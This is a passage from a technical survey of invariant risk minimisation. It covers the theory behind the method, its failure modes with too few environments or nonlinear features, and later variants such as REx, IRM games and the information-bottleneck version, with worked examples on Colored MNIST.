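IRMv1's result on Colored MNIST depended on a carefully tuned schedule. *DivIL* (2025), which reuses the original settings, reports that they came from a random search over 50 trials. Training ran for 501 steps, each using all 25,000 images from each environment, and λ rose to about 91,257 after 190 steps. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) also reports 190 warm-up steps but gives the inherited λ as one million, so the settings have changed as researchers passed them on.

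*When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) reran the original method with the jump in λ at different times and found that it worked only when λ jumped after roughly 200 to 300 steps. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network during training, made the method work consistently, even without a jump. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) introduces a related method, and got the best results from both that method and the original by raising the penalty sharply after about 100 passes through the data.

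The shape of the objective may explain some of this sensitivity. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) mapped the IRMv1 objective for a two-bit problem and found that the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one often goes uphill. Gradient descent starting from the ERM solution can then get stuck, unlike in the running example.

A more serious problem is that researchers often choose the settings by looking at the test environment. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as standard for Colored MNIST and quite difficult to avoid. Its own experiments, following earlier work, even used test performance to choose the range of settings to search. Someone with a real problem has no labelled data from the environments they are worried about. A good score obtained this way shows that some settings work, but not that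 anyone could have found them from the training environments alone.

The usual alternative, choosing the settings that best predict held-out training images, favours a λ close to zero because colour is just as useful for predicting those images. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) chose λ this way, but only from four values between 10,000 and 100,000, so it could not select a value near zero. Choosing the model with the smallest penalty isn't reliable either. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) compared variants of IRM that reached similarly low penalties on the training environments of Colored MNIST and found clear differences in their test performance.

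The REx paper suggests raising the penalty when the network starts to overfit the training environments, a rule that needs only training data. The paper hypothesises that the network has learned most of the useful features by then, and that the penalty can select the stable ones. The rule would not determine how high to raise λ.

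## When does invariant risk minimisation find the invariant predictor, and when does it fail?

IRM searches for a representation that is invariant across the training environments, but it is meant to predict well in unseen environments too. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to unseen ones if everything is linear and the training environments are numerous and varied enough.

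### The linear theorem

Their data model has two groups of hidden variables, Z1 and Z2:

- Y = b·Z1 + ε
- X = S(Z1, Z2)

Here b is a fixed list of coefficients, and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z1. Z2 may be related to Z1 and ε in any way, and the relation may change between environments. For example, Z2 may contain effects of Y. The analyst sees only X, which consists of d linear mixtures of the hidden variables. The mixing S is the same in every environment, and some linear function of X recovers Z1. Some list of coefficients v* therefore makes v*·X equal to b·Z1, and this is the predictor IRM should find. Unlike ICP's identification theorems, this result doesn't require normally distributed data, a causal graph or particular kinds of intervention.

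Let Φ be a linear representation of rank r, so it keeps r independent combinations of the inputs. For any coefficient vector v, let q_e(v) be the vector whose entries are the average products of each input with the prediction error Y − v·X in environment e. The training environments are in linear general position of degree r if, for every v other than v*, the vectors q_e(v) from these environments together span more than d − r dimensions. By the theorem, if the training environments meet this condition and the same final layer is optimal on Φ in all of them, the resulting predictor is v* and the layer is also optimal in every other environment.

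The proof is by contradiction. If the final layer is optimal in environment e, the prediction error is uncorrelated with every feature, so Φ maps q_e(v) to zero. A representation of rank r maps only a space of d − r dimensions to zero. If v were not v*, the lists q_e(v) would span more dimensions than that, so v must equal v*.

The required number of environments comes from counting equations. With m environments, the lists form a table with m rows and d columns. For the table to have rank d − r, its entries must satisfy (m − d + r)·r independent equations, while v has only d coefficients to adjust. In general, d free numbers can't satisfy more than d equations, so m environments are enough if (m − d + r)·r > d, or

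m > d − r + d/r

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that exceptions have measure zero, so they would require an exact coincidence. With d = 10 and r = 5, the formula gives 7. Their definition of general position requires more environments than this, so eight, although the theorem is worded as "at least", which would allow seven. The formula gives 19 for r = 1 and about 2.1 for r = 9, so a representation that discards less information needs fewer environments.

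For 392 inputs (two grids of 14 by 14 pixels) and a representation of rank 10, the theorem requires 422 environments. It can also require more environments than necessary. In the original version of the running example, d is 2 and r is 1, so the theorem requires four, but two were enough to rule out every linear predictor except the causal one and zero. Arjovsky and colleagues report that two are often enough in practice.

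They hoped to prove a similar result for nonlinear representations, in which each environment would remove one degree of freedom from the possible solutions. They could not find a nonlinear version of general position that holds almost everywhere, and left the question open.

### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied classification and found the exact number of environments at which linear IRM starts to work. In their model, the label Y is 1 or −1, with fixed probabilities. There are d_c invariant features and d_u unstable ones (which they call environmental). Given the label, all the features are normally distributed and independent. The invariant features have mean Y·μ_c and the same variance in every environment. The unstable features have mean Y·μ_e and variance σ_e², where μ_e and σ_e² depend on the environment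 e. The inputs combine all these features without losing information. The analyst has unlimited data from each environment, so any failure is due to the objective, not sampling error.

When the inputs are linear in the features, the result depends on whether the number of environments exceeds d_u:

- If it does, then under mild conditions every linear representation that meets IRM's constraint ignores the unstable features, unless the final layer is zero.
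- If it does not, and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some representation meets the constraint, uses unstable features and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor.

A small example shows how the second case arises. Suppose the two labels are equally common and the data have one invariant feature, z, with mean Y, and two unstable features, u1 and u2. The means of u1 and u2 are 3Y and Y in the first environment, and Y and 3Y in the second. All variances are 1. Although u1 and u2 are each unstable, their sum has mean 4Y and variance 2 given the label in both environments. The same final layer is therefore optimal for the sum in both, so IRM's constraint does not exclude the sum.

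In the last column of the table, the means of u1 and u2 are −3Y and −Y.

| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy when the relation reverses |
|---|---|---|
| z | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| u1 + u2 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| z and u1 + u2 | 99.9% | 1.0% |

Linear IRM chooses the predictor in the last row because it has the lowest training risk. By symmetry, ERM with a linear classifier gives u1 and u2 equal weights and learns the same predictor, so the invariance constraint has no effect here.

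The general proof works in the same way, using a combination p of the unstable features whose mean p·μ_e is the same multiple of σ_e² in every environment, because the optimal weight on such a combination is the same everywhere. This condition gives one linear equation per environment in d_u unknowns, so a solution exists as long as there are no more environments than unstable features. Adding the combination to the invariant features gives the predictor strictly more information, which lowers its training risk.

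A third environment, in which u1 and u2 both have mean Y, would solve the problem in the example. With equal variances, the optimal final layer can be the same everywhere only if the representation maps the three mean vectors (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1) to the same point. These vectors do not lie on a line, so the representation must map every combination of u1 and u2 to zero. In general, d_u + 1 sufficiently different means have the same effect, with an extra condition if the variances differ.

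The predictor that uses only u1 + u2 illustrates another of their results. With too few environments, some predictor that meets the constraint uses no invariant features. It beats the best invariant predictor in every environment where its signal-to-noise ratio is higher than that of all the invariant features combined, unless the classes are very unbalanced. IRM's solution can therefore be very far from the invariant one. This is most likely when there are far fewer environments than unstable features, since each environment adds an equation that p must satisfy.

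Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold with three invariant and six unstable features. A predictor could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features and 99.8% using the unstable ones, as long as the unstable features' relation to the label did not change. With up to six environments, IRM performed about as well as ERM, and both failed when that relation reversed. With exactly six, IRM occasionally found the invariant solution, perhaps because the misleading solution is then a single point that training can miss. With more than six, IRM came close to the invariant predictor. Training was unstable and often ended at the ERM solution, so λ and the learning rate needed careful tuning.

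In this model, five invariant and five unstable features require six environments, compared with eight under Arjovsky and colleagues' assumption. Rosenfeld and colleagues also criticise the earlier theorem because the number of environments it requires depends on the representation's rank, r, but the theorem does not link r to the training objective, so nothing guarantees that training produces a high-rank representation.

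### Nonlinear features

When the inputs are a nonlinear function of the features, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that is nearly perfect by IRM's standard but useless in unfamiliar environments. In the space of unstable features, they draw a ball around the mean for each combination of environment and label. The representation returns only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them. Because the final layer has the weights that ERM would choose, the predictor matches the best invariant predictor inside the balls and the ERM predictor outside them.

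The proof uses the fact that points from a normal distribution in many dimensions lie at nearly the same distance from its mean. With 100 unstable features of variance 1, this distance is about 10. At most e^(−12.5) of the training data, or roughly four examples in a million, lies outside balls of radius √200, or about 14. The penalty is proportional to the square of this share, so it is close to zero. On the few training examples outside the balls, the predictor does better than the invariant one because it also uses the unstable features. The number of samples an analyst would need to tell the two predictors apart grows exponentially with the number of unstable features.

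If a new environment's mean is far enough from all the training means, almost every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the relation between the unstable features and the label also reverses strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on more than about 97% of examples.

Kamath and colleagues object that this example relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can memorise where the training data lie. The theorem also shows only that such a predictor exists, not that training a neural network would produce it. Still, it shows that a near-zero penalty on the training data is almost no evidence of how the predictor behaves elsewhere. A trained network's behaviour there depends on its architecture and training procedure. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that training environments covering the whole range of possibilities would solve the problem,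 but that ERM could then be expected to do just as well.

### When the penalty accepts the wrong predictor

The failures described so far occur when the training environments are too few or too similar to one another to be informative. Kamath and colleagues found a failure that adding environments does not fix. In their two-bit version of Colored MNIST (with classes coded as 1 and −1), the shape flip rate α is the probability that the shape bit differs from the label. IRM and its version with a linear final layer agree at the original α of 0.25, but disagree when α is 0.1 and the training environments have colour flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25.

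In the table, the loss is half the squared error, and the test environment has a colour flip rate of 0.9.

| Predictor | Prediction when both bits are 1 | Prediction when only the shape bit is 1 | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, any final layer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, linear final layer | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |
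| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |

The linear version depends on colour more than ERM does and has a higher test loss. All three trained predictors choose the class that the shape bit indicates, so they differ only in confidence.

This happens because a linear final layer applied to a single number can only rescale it. When both bits are 1, the average of Y is 0.946 in the first training environment and 0.929 in the second, so the prediction of 0.956 is too high in both. When only the shape bit is 1, the averages are 0.385 and 0.5, so the prediction of 0.294 is too low in both. Scaling the predictions down would reduce the first error and increase the second. In each environment the two effects cancel exactly, so the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is zero. This predictor is not invariant under the original definition, because an unrestricted final layer could correct each value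 separately.

Adding more environments doesn't help, because for any fixed predictor this derivative is a linear function of the colour flip rate. If it is zero at two different rates, it is zero at all of them. For predictors that treat the two classes symmetrically, let a and b be the predictions in the table's second and third columns. The derivative is zero at every colour flip rate only if a = b, which means the predictor ignores colour, or if a and b satisfy both a + b = 1/(1 − 2α) and a second equation. Those two equations have solutions with a ≠ b only when 8α(1 − α) < 1, so α must be below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. The original Colored MNIST uses α = 0.25, so it happens to avoid the problem.

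When these extra solutions exist, the choice between them and the right one depends on training loss. With α at 0.1, the linear version picks the wrong solution whenever the average colour flip rate in training is below about 0.28. A larger λ then moves IRMv1 from the ERM predictor towards the wrong solution, increasing its dependence on colour. A similar failure occurs with the logistic loss.

This failure was milder in neural networks. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST with the new flip rates, using 100 random choices of settings and training data. IRMv1 did about as well as ERM on the test environment, rather than clearly worse. Its disadvantage was clearer with an architecture that processed the greyscale image and the colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit problem.

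The wrong predictor has different losses in the two training environments, while the invariant one has the same loss in both. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) therefore proposes repairing IRMv1 by adding a penalty on the variance of the losses across environments.

### When the principle picks the wrong predictor

Even with an unrestricted final layer and enough environments to identify every invariant predictor, IRM can choose a poor one. Kamath and colleagues give an example with a label Y that is 1 or −1 and two inputs, X1 and X2, that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average of Y is 0.3·X1 given X1 alone, and 0.3·X2 given X2 alone. The relation between Y and the two inputs together changes across environments, so an invariant predictor can use only one of them.

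X1 takes each of its values a third of the time. X2 is zero with probability 1/3 + 2θ, where θ varies between environments and lies between −1/6 and 1/3. The loss is 0.47 for the predictor based on X1 and 0.47 + 0.09θ for the one based on X2. If θ is negative in all the training environments, the predictor based on X2 has the lower training loss, so IRM chooses it. But as θ approaches 1/3, X2 is almost always zero and that predictor's loss approaches 0.50, which is no better than always predicting zero, so the predictor based on X1 has the lower worst-case loss.

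The difference in loss is small, but the example shows that being invariant and accurate in training does not guarantee the lowest out-of-distribution risk. Here the whole distribution of Y given X2 is invariant, so ICP's stricter condition does not exclude X2 either. ICP would return the empty set, since {X1} and {X2} both pass and share no variable. Requiring the features and the label to have the same joint distribution in every environment would exclude X2, but it would also exclude every representation when class proportions differ between environments.

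IRM also works only if the invariance found in training holds in other environments. Kamath and colleagues consider environments described by a parameter, such as the colour flip rate. If the probabilities only have to vary continuously with this parameter, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the probabilities can behave differently outside the range those environments cover. If the probabilities vary analytically, their behaviour over a small range determines their behaviour everywhere. Two environments are then almost always enough for full IRM if the inputs and the label take finitely many values.

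This is consistent with Rosenfeld and colleagues' requirement of more than d_u environments. Finitely many input values can be grouped into features in only finitely many ways, and two environments almost always rule out the unstable groupings. Continuous features allow infinitely many combinations, such as weighted sums of u1 and u2, and some may happen to look stable in a few environments.

### Exact invariance and finite data

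With finite samples, no useful predictor is likely to be exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues used three two-bit environments with a shape flip rate of 0.25 and colour flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They then changed each rate by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error. The exact constraint with a linear final layer gave the right predictor before the change, but afterwards only the predictor that always returns zero satisfied it. IRMv1 was robust to the change at moderate values of λ, but at large values it also switched abruptly to the zero predictor.

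Arjovsky and colleagues expected IRM to return an approximately invariant predictor when the data are only approximately invariant. This seems right for IRMv1 at moderate λ, but not for the exact constraint. An analyst can safely raise λ as the data grow, but not too quickly.

### When does ERM do just as well?

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares how much data ERM and IRM need. The comparison depends mainly on whether the average of Y given all the inputs is the same in every environment. If it is, the environments differ only in how often each input occurs, which is called covariate shift. ERM and IRM then have the same solution with unlimited data, provided every environment covers the full range of inputs and the candidate models include the right one.

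For a finite set of H candidate models, let ν be the tolerated excess risk, δ the tolerated probability of failure, and L a bound on the loss. With squared error, the sufficient sample sizes are:

- for ERM, (8L²/ν²)·log(2H/δ)
- for IRM, the larger of (8L²/ν²)·log(4H/δ) and a term that does not depend on H

With a million candidate models and δ = 0.05, the first term for IRM is only about 4% larger than the ERM figure, so neither method is clearly better under covariate shift. Covariate shift may be common in image classification, where people usually assign labels by looking at the image. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly note that ERM has a good chance of success if labelling is nearly deterministic and the same everywhere.

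IRM has the advantage over ERM when the inputs include effects of Y, or when a hidden confounder links an unstable input to Y. In these cases, ERM relies on the unstable inputs even with unlimited data. For linear models, IRM comes within a distance √ε of the right coefficients with a sample size proportional to 1/ε², so halving the distance multiplies the sample size in this bound by 16.

The result requires the environments to satisfy a strengthened form of linear general position. It extends to models in which Y is a polynomial of the causes, but the number of environments must then grow like n^p for n inputs and a polynomial of degree p. With ten inputs and a cubic polynomial, that is on the order of 1,000 environments. A later correction to the paper fixed an error in the proof of the linear result and left the main conclusions unchanged.

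Experiments compared IRM with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on four versions of Colored MNIST, using 1,000 to 60,000 training images. The two methods performed similarly in the covariate-shift version, where colour and label were correlated only because of how the images were selected. IRM did better in the original version, where the label determines the colour, in a confounded version, and in a mixture of the two. In the confounded version, IRM's error was 45% and ERM's was 70%. Random guessing would give 50%, so IRM avoided most of the harm from relying on colour but learned little from the digits' shapes.

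### Can a fast algorithm find the invariant features?

Earlier work showed that selecting an invariant set of variables exactly is NP-hard. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove a related result for learned features. They describe problems in which the data are enough to identify the invariant direction, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find it if a certain computational hardness assumption holds.

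The assumption concerns a problem in which a target Y depends on a list of inputs Z only through one hidden direction, most of whose coefficients are zero. Exhaustive search can find this direction from polynomially many samples, but by assumption no polynomial-time algorithm can. To turn this into an invariance problem, Zhou and colleagues draw fresh samples of Z and Y for each environment and add one unstable input, equal to Y times a number that depends on the environment, plus noise. The hidden direction is then the invariant one. Any polynomial-time algorithm that found it would also solve the original problem, which contradicts the assumption. Two environments are enough for this argument.

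The assumption is unproven. It is motivated by the planted clique problem, finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network, but the authors do not claim that it follows from the believed hardness of that problem. In the construction, the single unstable input is easy to detect because its covariance with Y changes between environments. The hard part is finding the predictive direction within Z, whose relation to Y is the same in every environment. The result therefore shows that invariance does not make a hard search easy, but it does not show that the difficulty comes from removing unstable features.

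A separate part of the paper considers how much data is needed when computing time is unlimited. The model is linear and normal, with d inputs and an invariant subspace of k dimensions. A diversity parameter, γ, measures how much the average unstable features, given the invariant ones, differ between environments. It uses the coordinate that differs most. With n samples in each of E environments, and enough diversity, the smallest achievable squared error in the subspace is proportional to

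k(d − k)/(nE)

The numerator is the number of free parameters needed to describe a k-dimensional subspace. With d = 20 and k = 4, it is 64.

If the environments differ only in how the unstable features depend on Y, there is a critical sample size per environment, proportional to

k(d − k)/(Eγ²)

Every estimator has a large worst-case error well below this size, but some estimator has a squared error proportional to k(d − k)/(nEγ²) well above it. Halving the diversity γ therefore quadruples the data required. If the unstable features depend on Y in the same way in all environments, γ is zero and no amount of data identifies the invariant subspace.

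A large γ alone is not enough, because one unstable feature may vary greatly while another hardly varies. The γ² formula assumes that the environments disturb every unstable direction sufficiently. The paper's general condition for this requires at least d − k + 1 environments, where d − k is the number of unstable dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same threshold, although here it is sufficient but not always necessary.

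In simulations with 20 inputs, four of them invariant, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant inputs found from 20% to 100%, and raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100%. These simulations contained many inputs that looked almost invariant, but they did not use the construction in the hardness proof.

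The experiments on Colored MNIST are harder to interpret. As diversity increased, worst-group accuracy (accuracy in the group where a model does worst) rose from 61% to 84% for IRM and from 54% to 76% for ERM. But IRM was already seven points ahead when γ was zero and the environments were identical. Identical environments contain no information about which features are unstable, so that lead must have another cause.

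The hardness result describes a worst case. Zhou and colleagues list several conditions under which faster methods can work, such as when stable and unstable features differ clearly in their correlations with Y. They suggest measuring how much these correlations vary between environments before blaming the algorithm for a failure. If the correlations vary little, data from more varied environments is likely to help more than additional data from similar ones.

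### Assumptions and outcomes

| Source | Assumptions | Outcome | Cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | Linear model, more than d − r + d/r environments in general position | Invariance in training extends to all environments | None |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Normal features, linear mixing, more environments than unstable features | Linear IRM finds the invariant predictor | None |
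| Rosenfeld and colleagues | The same, but no more environments than unstable features | The best solution uses unstable features | Too few environments |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Normal features, nonlinear mixing, distant test environment | A predictor with almost no penalty behaves like ERM | Environments that do not cover the test conditions, and a penalty that is almost zero there |
| Kamath and colleagues | Two bits, shape flip rate of 0.1, low colour flip rates in training | The linear version does worse than ERM | The penalty |
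| Kamath and colleagues | Several invariant predictors whose losses vary differently | IRM may choose one with a worse worst case | The principle |
| Kamath and colleagues | Slightly inaccurate flip rates, exact constraint | Only the zero predictor remains | Demanding exact invariance from finite data |
| *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* | Covariate shift, with the right model available | ERM and IRM perform similarly | None, but IRM has no advantage |
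| *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* | Effects of Y or confounders, polynomial model, enough varied environments | IRM approaches the right predictor and ERM does not | None for IRM |
| Zhou and colleagues | Hidden sparse direction and an unproven hardness assumption | The data identify the direction, but no fast algorithm finds it | Computing time |

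## What do the modified versions of invariant risk minimisation repair?

IRM fails for several unrelated reasons, so no single change could repair it. Most later versions keep IRMv1's form, a training loss plus a penalty, and change one part.

### Equal risk instead of an equal final layer

Risk extrapolation (REx) replaces the invariance condition itself. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, who introduced it in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), look for a predictor with the same expected loss in every environment. Their preferred form, V-REx, minimises

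Σ_e R_e(f) + β·Var(R_1, …, R_m)

where m is the number of training environments and β sets the strength of the penalty. The idea comes from minimising the worst weighted sum of risks when some weights may be negative, as in NegDRO. Negative weights represent environments that differ from the training environments in the same ways as these differ from one another, but by more.

For linear structural equation models, they prove that equal risks identify the causal coefficients if, for each input, the environments include three interventions that fix it at different values. Fixing an input at x makes the risk, here the expected squared error, a quadratic function of x. A non-constant quadratic takes any given value at most twice, so three equal risks mean the risk doesn't depend on x.

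The theorem requires the noise in Y to stay the same. In the original version of the running example, its variance q rises from 10 to 20 along with that of the noise in X1, and the risk of the predictor a·X1 + b·X2 is

q·[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b²

This is the same for both values of q only if the bracket is zero, so b = 1 and a = 0. The only predictor with equal risks is X2, the effect of Y.

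| Predictor | Risks | Variance of risks | Summed IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20, 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Causal, X1 | 10, 20 | 25 | 0 |
| Pooled ERM | 0.92, 0.96 | 0.0004 | 0.687 |
| Effect, X2 | 1, 1 | 0 | 8 |

The V-REx objective is therefore lower for X2 than for the causal predictor at every β, and when β is very large, the weight on the cause, already small under ERM, shrinks towards zero.

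Krueger and colleagues derived the same result and also found it in their experiments. In one version of the synthetic task where the noise in Y varied, the mean squared error of the weights on the effects was 19.2 for REx and 0.10 for IRM. They tried subtracting the variance of Y from each risk, but this did not help. In the running example, the subtraction would change the causal predictor's risks from 10 and 20 to −10 and −20, which are still unequal. The right amount to subtract is the variance of the noise in Y, which the analyst doesn't know.

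Unlike IRM, REx also responds to covariate shift. On the original Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy and IRM 66.9%. The authors then made the training environments differ in their class proportions, their mix of digits or their shades of colour, and V-REx did better than IRM each time. Under severe imbalance, they tried 340 random settings for each method. IRM never beat random guessing, and V-REx did so in only 4% of trials for class proportions, 24% for digits and 2% for colours.

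### Combining the penalties

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* adds the V-REx penalty to IRMv1 to exclude the colour-dependent predictor that IRMv1 accepts in Kamath and colleagues' two-bit example. The paper proves that, in the two-bit problem, the IRMv1 and V-REx conditions together allow exactly the same predictors as the original IRM constraint for any shape flip rate strictly between 0 and 1.

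This repair assumes that the shape flip rate, and therefore the label noise, is the same in every environment. In the table above, the only predictor with equal risks has an IRMv1 penalty of 8, so no predictor has both equal risks and zero penalty.

The method also changes how training balances the three objectives. A predictor is Pareto optimal if no other predictor is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. Minimising a weighted sum can miss some Pareto-optimal predictors whatever the weights, so the method adjusts the weights during training. It starts with ERM and then aims for preset relative priorities, usually 1 for the training loss, 10^10 for the IRMv1 penalty and 10^12 for the V-REx penalty.

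On a version of Colored MNIST based on the two-bit failure, IRMv1 reached 76.8%, V-REx alone 82.9%, a fixed weighted sum of all three objectives 81.6%, and the Pareto method 83.7%. Most of the Pareto method's gain over IRMv1 therefore came from the V-REx penalty. The paper also proposes using the penalties to choose between trained models. In a separate test on Colored MNIST, selecting models this way raised IRMv1's accuracy in the worst environment from 9.9% to 24.2%, still far below random guessing.

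*Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) interprets the IRMv1 penalty as a form of total variation, a measure of how much a function changes. It proposes a version that uses absolute derivatives instead of squared ones. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) learns the strength of this penalty, λ, during training. One step reduces the total objective and another strengthens the penalty. This addresses the tuning of λ, but not the lack of information when there are too few environments.

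### A game between environments

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, use no penalty. They give each environment its own final layer and average these layers to form the predictor's final layer. Training updates the layers in turn, each to reduce the loss in its own environment. At a Nash equilibrium, changing any one layer alone would not reduce the loss in its environment.

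An equilibrium satisfies IRM's constraint because the average of the layers is optimal in every environment. Suppose instead that there are m environments and some layer w′ would do better than the average in environment e. Setting e's layer to m·w′ minus the sum of the other layers would make the average equal to w′ and improve the result in e, which is impossible at an equilibrium. The argument works for any class of final layers that is closed under addition and scaling, including nonlinear ones. With sufficiently flexible layers, the game therefore avoids the two-bit failure in principle, because that failure depends on a linear final layer.

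However, training may never reach an equilibrium. Take environments A and C of the running example, with both inputs as features. The best weight on X2 is 1/2 in A and 1/5 in C, so each update of A's layer raises the average weight by 0.3, and each update of C's layer lowers it by the same amount. Because the average is over two layers, the updated layer has to move by 0.6 each time. As a result, A's weight on X2 rises and C's falls, both without limit.

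Ahuja and colleagues saw similar oscillations on coloured images of clothing. Training accuracy alternated between about 88%, when the predictor relied on colour, and 75%, when it relied on colour much less. They used a threshold chosen from the accuracy plot to stop training in the low-accuracy phase, which requires knowing that the predictor is better in that phase.

The best version of the game reached 70.2% accuracy on the clothing images, compared with 55.3% for IRMv1. IRMv1 had a slightly higher average on the other three datasets, and the game's clearest benefit was more consistent results. On Colored MNIST, for example, IRMv1 averaged 62.8% with a standard deviation of 9.6 points, while the game averaged 59.9% with a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

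### Does the starting representation matter more than the penalty?

In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou tested nine methods on Colored MNIST, including IRMv1 and V-REx. All nine failed at every penalty strength tried when training started from random weights. Pretraining with ERM helped, but too much pretraining could lower accuracy by more than 20 points.

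They also started six of the methods from a network that already did not use colour. Even with the largest penalty in their search range, training moved the network back towards using colour. The penalties were therefore too weak to keep a good solution, although they were also too strong to optimise from a random start.

Their remedy is to build a varied set of features first:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, and divide the training examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
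2. Train a new model to minimise the larger of its average losses on the two groups, so that it can't rely only on the features that the first model used. Further rounds add more groups.
3. Train one network whose representation can reproduce the predictions of all these models, using a separate linear layer for each.

The table gives test accuracy on Colored MNIST for each starting point. In the last column, the representation was frozen, so training could change only the final classifier.

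| Method | Random start | ERM first | Rich features | Rich features, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| V-REx | 53.1% | 69.3% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| ERM | 27.3% | 27.3% | 43.4% | 35.6% |

The settings were chosen by looking at the test environment, which favours the "ERM first" column because its results depend heavily on the length of pretraining. On this task, ERM still needs an invariance penalty even with rich features.

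The result was different for Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital not used in training. With settings chosen on held-out training images, ERM reached 66.6%, and IRMv1 after ERM pretraining reached 68.6%. With frozen rich features from two rounds of feature discovery, ERM reached 78.2% and IRMv1 78.0%. The improvement came from the features, and the invariance penalty added nothing. A third round lowered both scores to about 73%.

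### When the stable features already determine the label

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) calls invariant features fully informative if the rest of the input adds no information about the label once those features are known, and partially informative otherwise. In the original Colored MNIST, the invariant features are partially informative, because colour depends on the final label and so carries information about the label noise. If people label pictures of animals by the animal's shape alone, shape is fully informative.

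An example with two inputs shows why invariance is not enough in the fully informative case. Let z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y equal z. A second input, u, equals z with a probability that varies between environments but is always above one half. Consider a classifier that predicts 1 when

w_z·z + w_u·u > ½(w_z + w_u)

Every such classifier with w_z larger than the absolute value of w_u makes no errors in any training environment. If the loss is the error rate, they all satisfy IRM's constraint, and adding environments of the same kind would not rule any of them out.

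The weight on u becomes harmful when u takes values not seen in training. With weights of 1 on z and 0.5 on u, the threshold is 0.75. If z is 1 and u is −1, the score of 0.5 falls below the threshold, so the classifier gives the wrong answer.

The information-bottleneck version of IRM therefore also minimises the entropy of the representation, which is roughly the number of bits needed to record its value. If u matches z 90% of the time, z alone has an entropy of 1 bit, and z and u together have about 1.47 bits. u alone also has an entropy of 1 bit, but using it gives a 10% error rate. Of the representations that give no errors, z has the lowest entropy.

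Compression can't replace invariance when the features are only partially informative. Suppose Y depends on two stable inputs, with some label noise, and an unstable input is a noisy copy of Y that predicts it better than the stable pair does. The unstable input takes 1 bit and the stable pair takes 2, so an entropy penalty alone would choose the unstable input, which the invariance constraint excludes.

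In practice, the method adds γ·Var(Φ) to the IRMv1 objective for each environment, because variance sets an upper limit on entropy. But in the original running example, when λ is very large, any γ above 1 makes the zero predictor preferable to the causal one.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that minimising entropy works in the fully informative case even if the unstable features take new values, whereas ERM and IRM fail. They assume that the stable features take no new values, that a gap separates the classes, and that in training the unstable features are a linear function of the stable ones plus noise. The first assumption is hard to avoid because, if the stable features may take new values and a gap separates the classes, many boundaries fit the training data equally well, and no algorithm can be sure of choosing the right one.

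In a synthetic classification task with fully informative features and three environments, IRM had a 45% error rate and the information-bottleneck version had a 0% error rate. With six environments, that version's error rate rose to 43%, while ERM with only the entropy penalty had a 2% error rate. The theorem concerns the best solution to the objective, but training with both penalties did not reliably find it.

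### Networks that memorise the training data

A network large enough to memorise its training examples can bring its loss close to zero in every environment. The risks are then equal and their derivatives are close to zero, so the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties both disappear, whether or not the network uses colour. Krueger and colleagues found that ERM alone eventually minimised both penalties on Colored MNIST. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) proves that fitting the training data perfectly can make invariance impossible.

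Bayesian IRM addresses uncertainty from limited data. IRMv1 checks whether a single final layer is optimal in each environment. The Bayesian version instead uses each environment's posterior distribution over final layers, which describes how plausible each layer is given that environment's data. An invariant representation should give the same posterior in every environment.

*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) instead limits the size of the network with a sparsity constraint throughout training. This leaves less room for unstable features, but too tight a constraint could also remove useful ones. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* applies the idea behind REx to the IRMv1 penalty, extrapolating it beyond the training environments to imitate a more varied set. All of these methods still need environments that differ in informative ways.

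### Recovering the hidden features

Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that linear IRM can fail unless there are more environments than unstable features. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same data model but avoids IRM's difficult optimisation. The method compares the class means across environments and discards every direction in which they vary, because only the means of the unstable features change.

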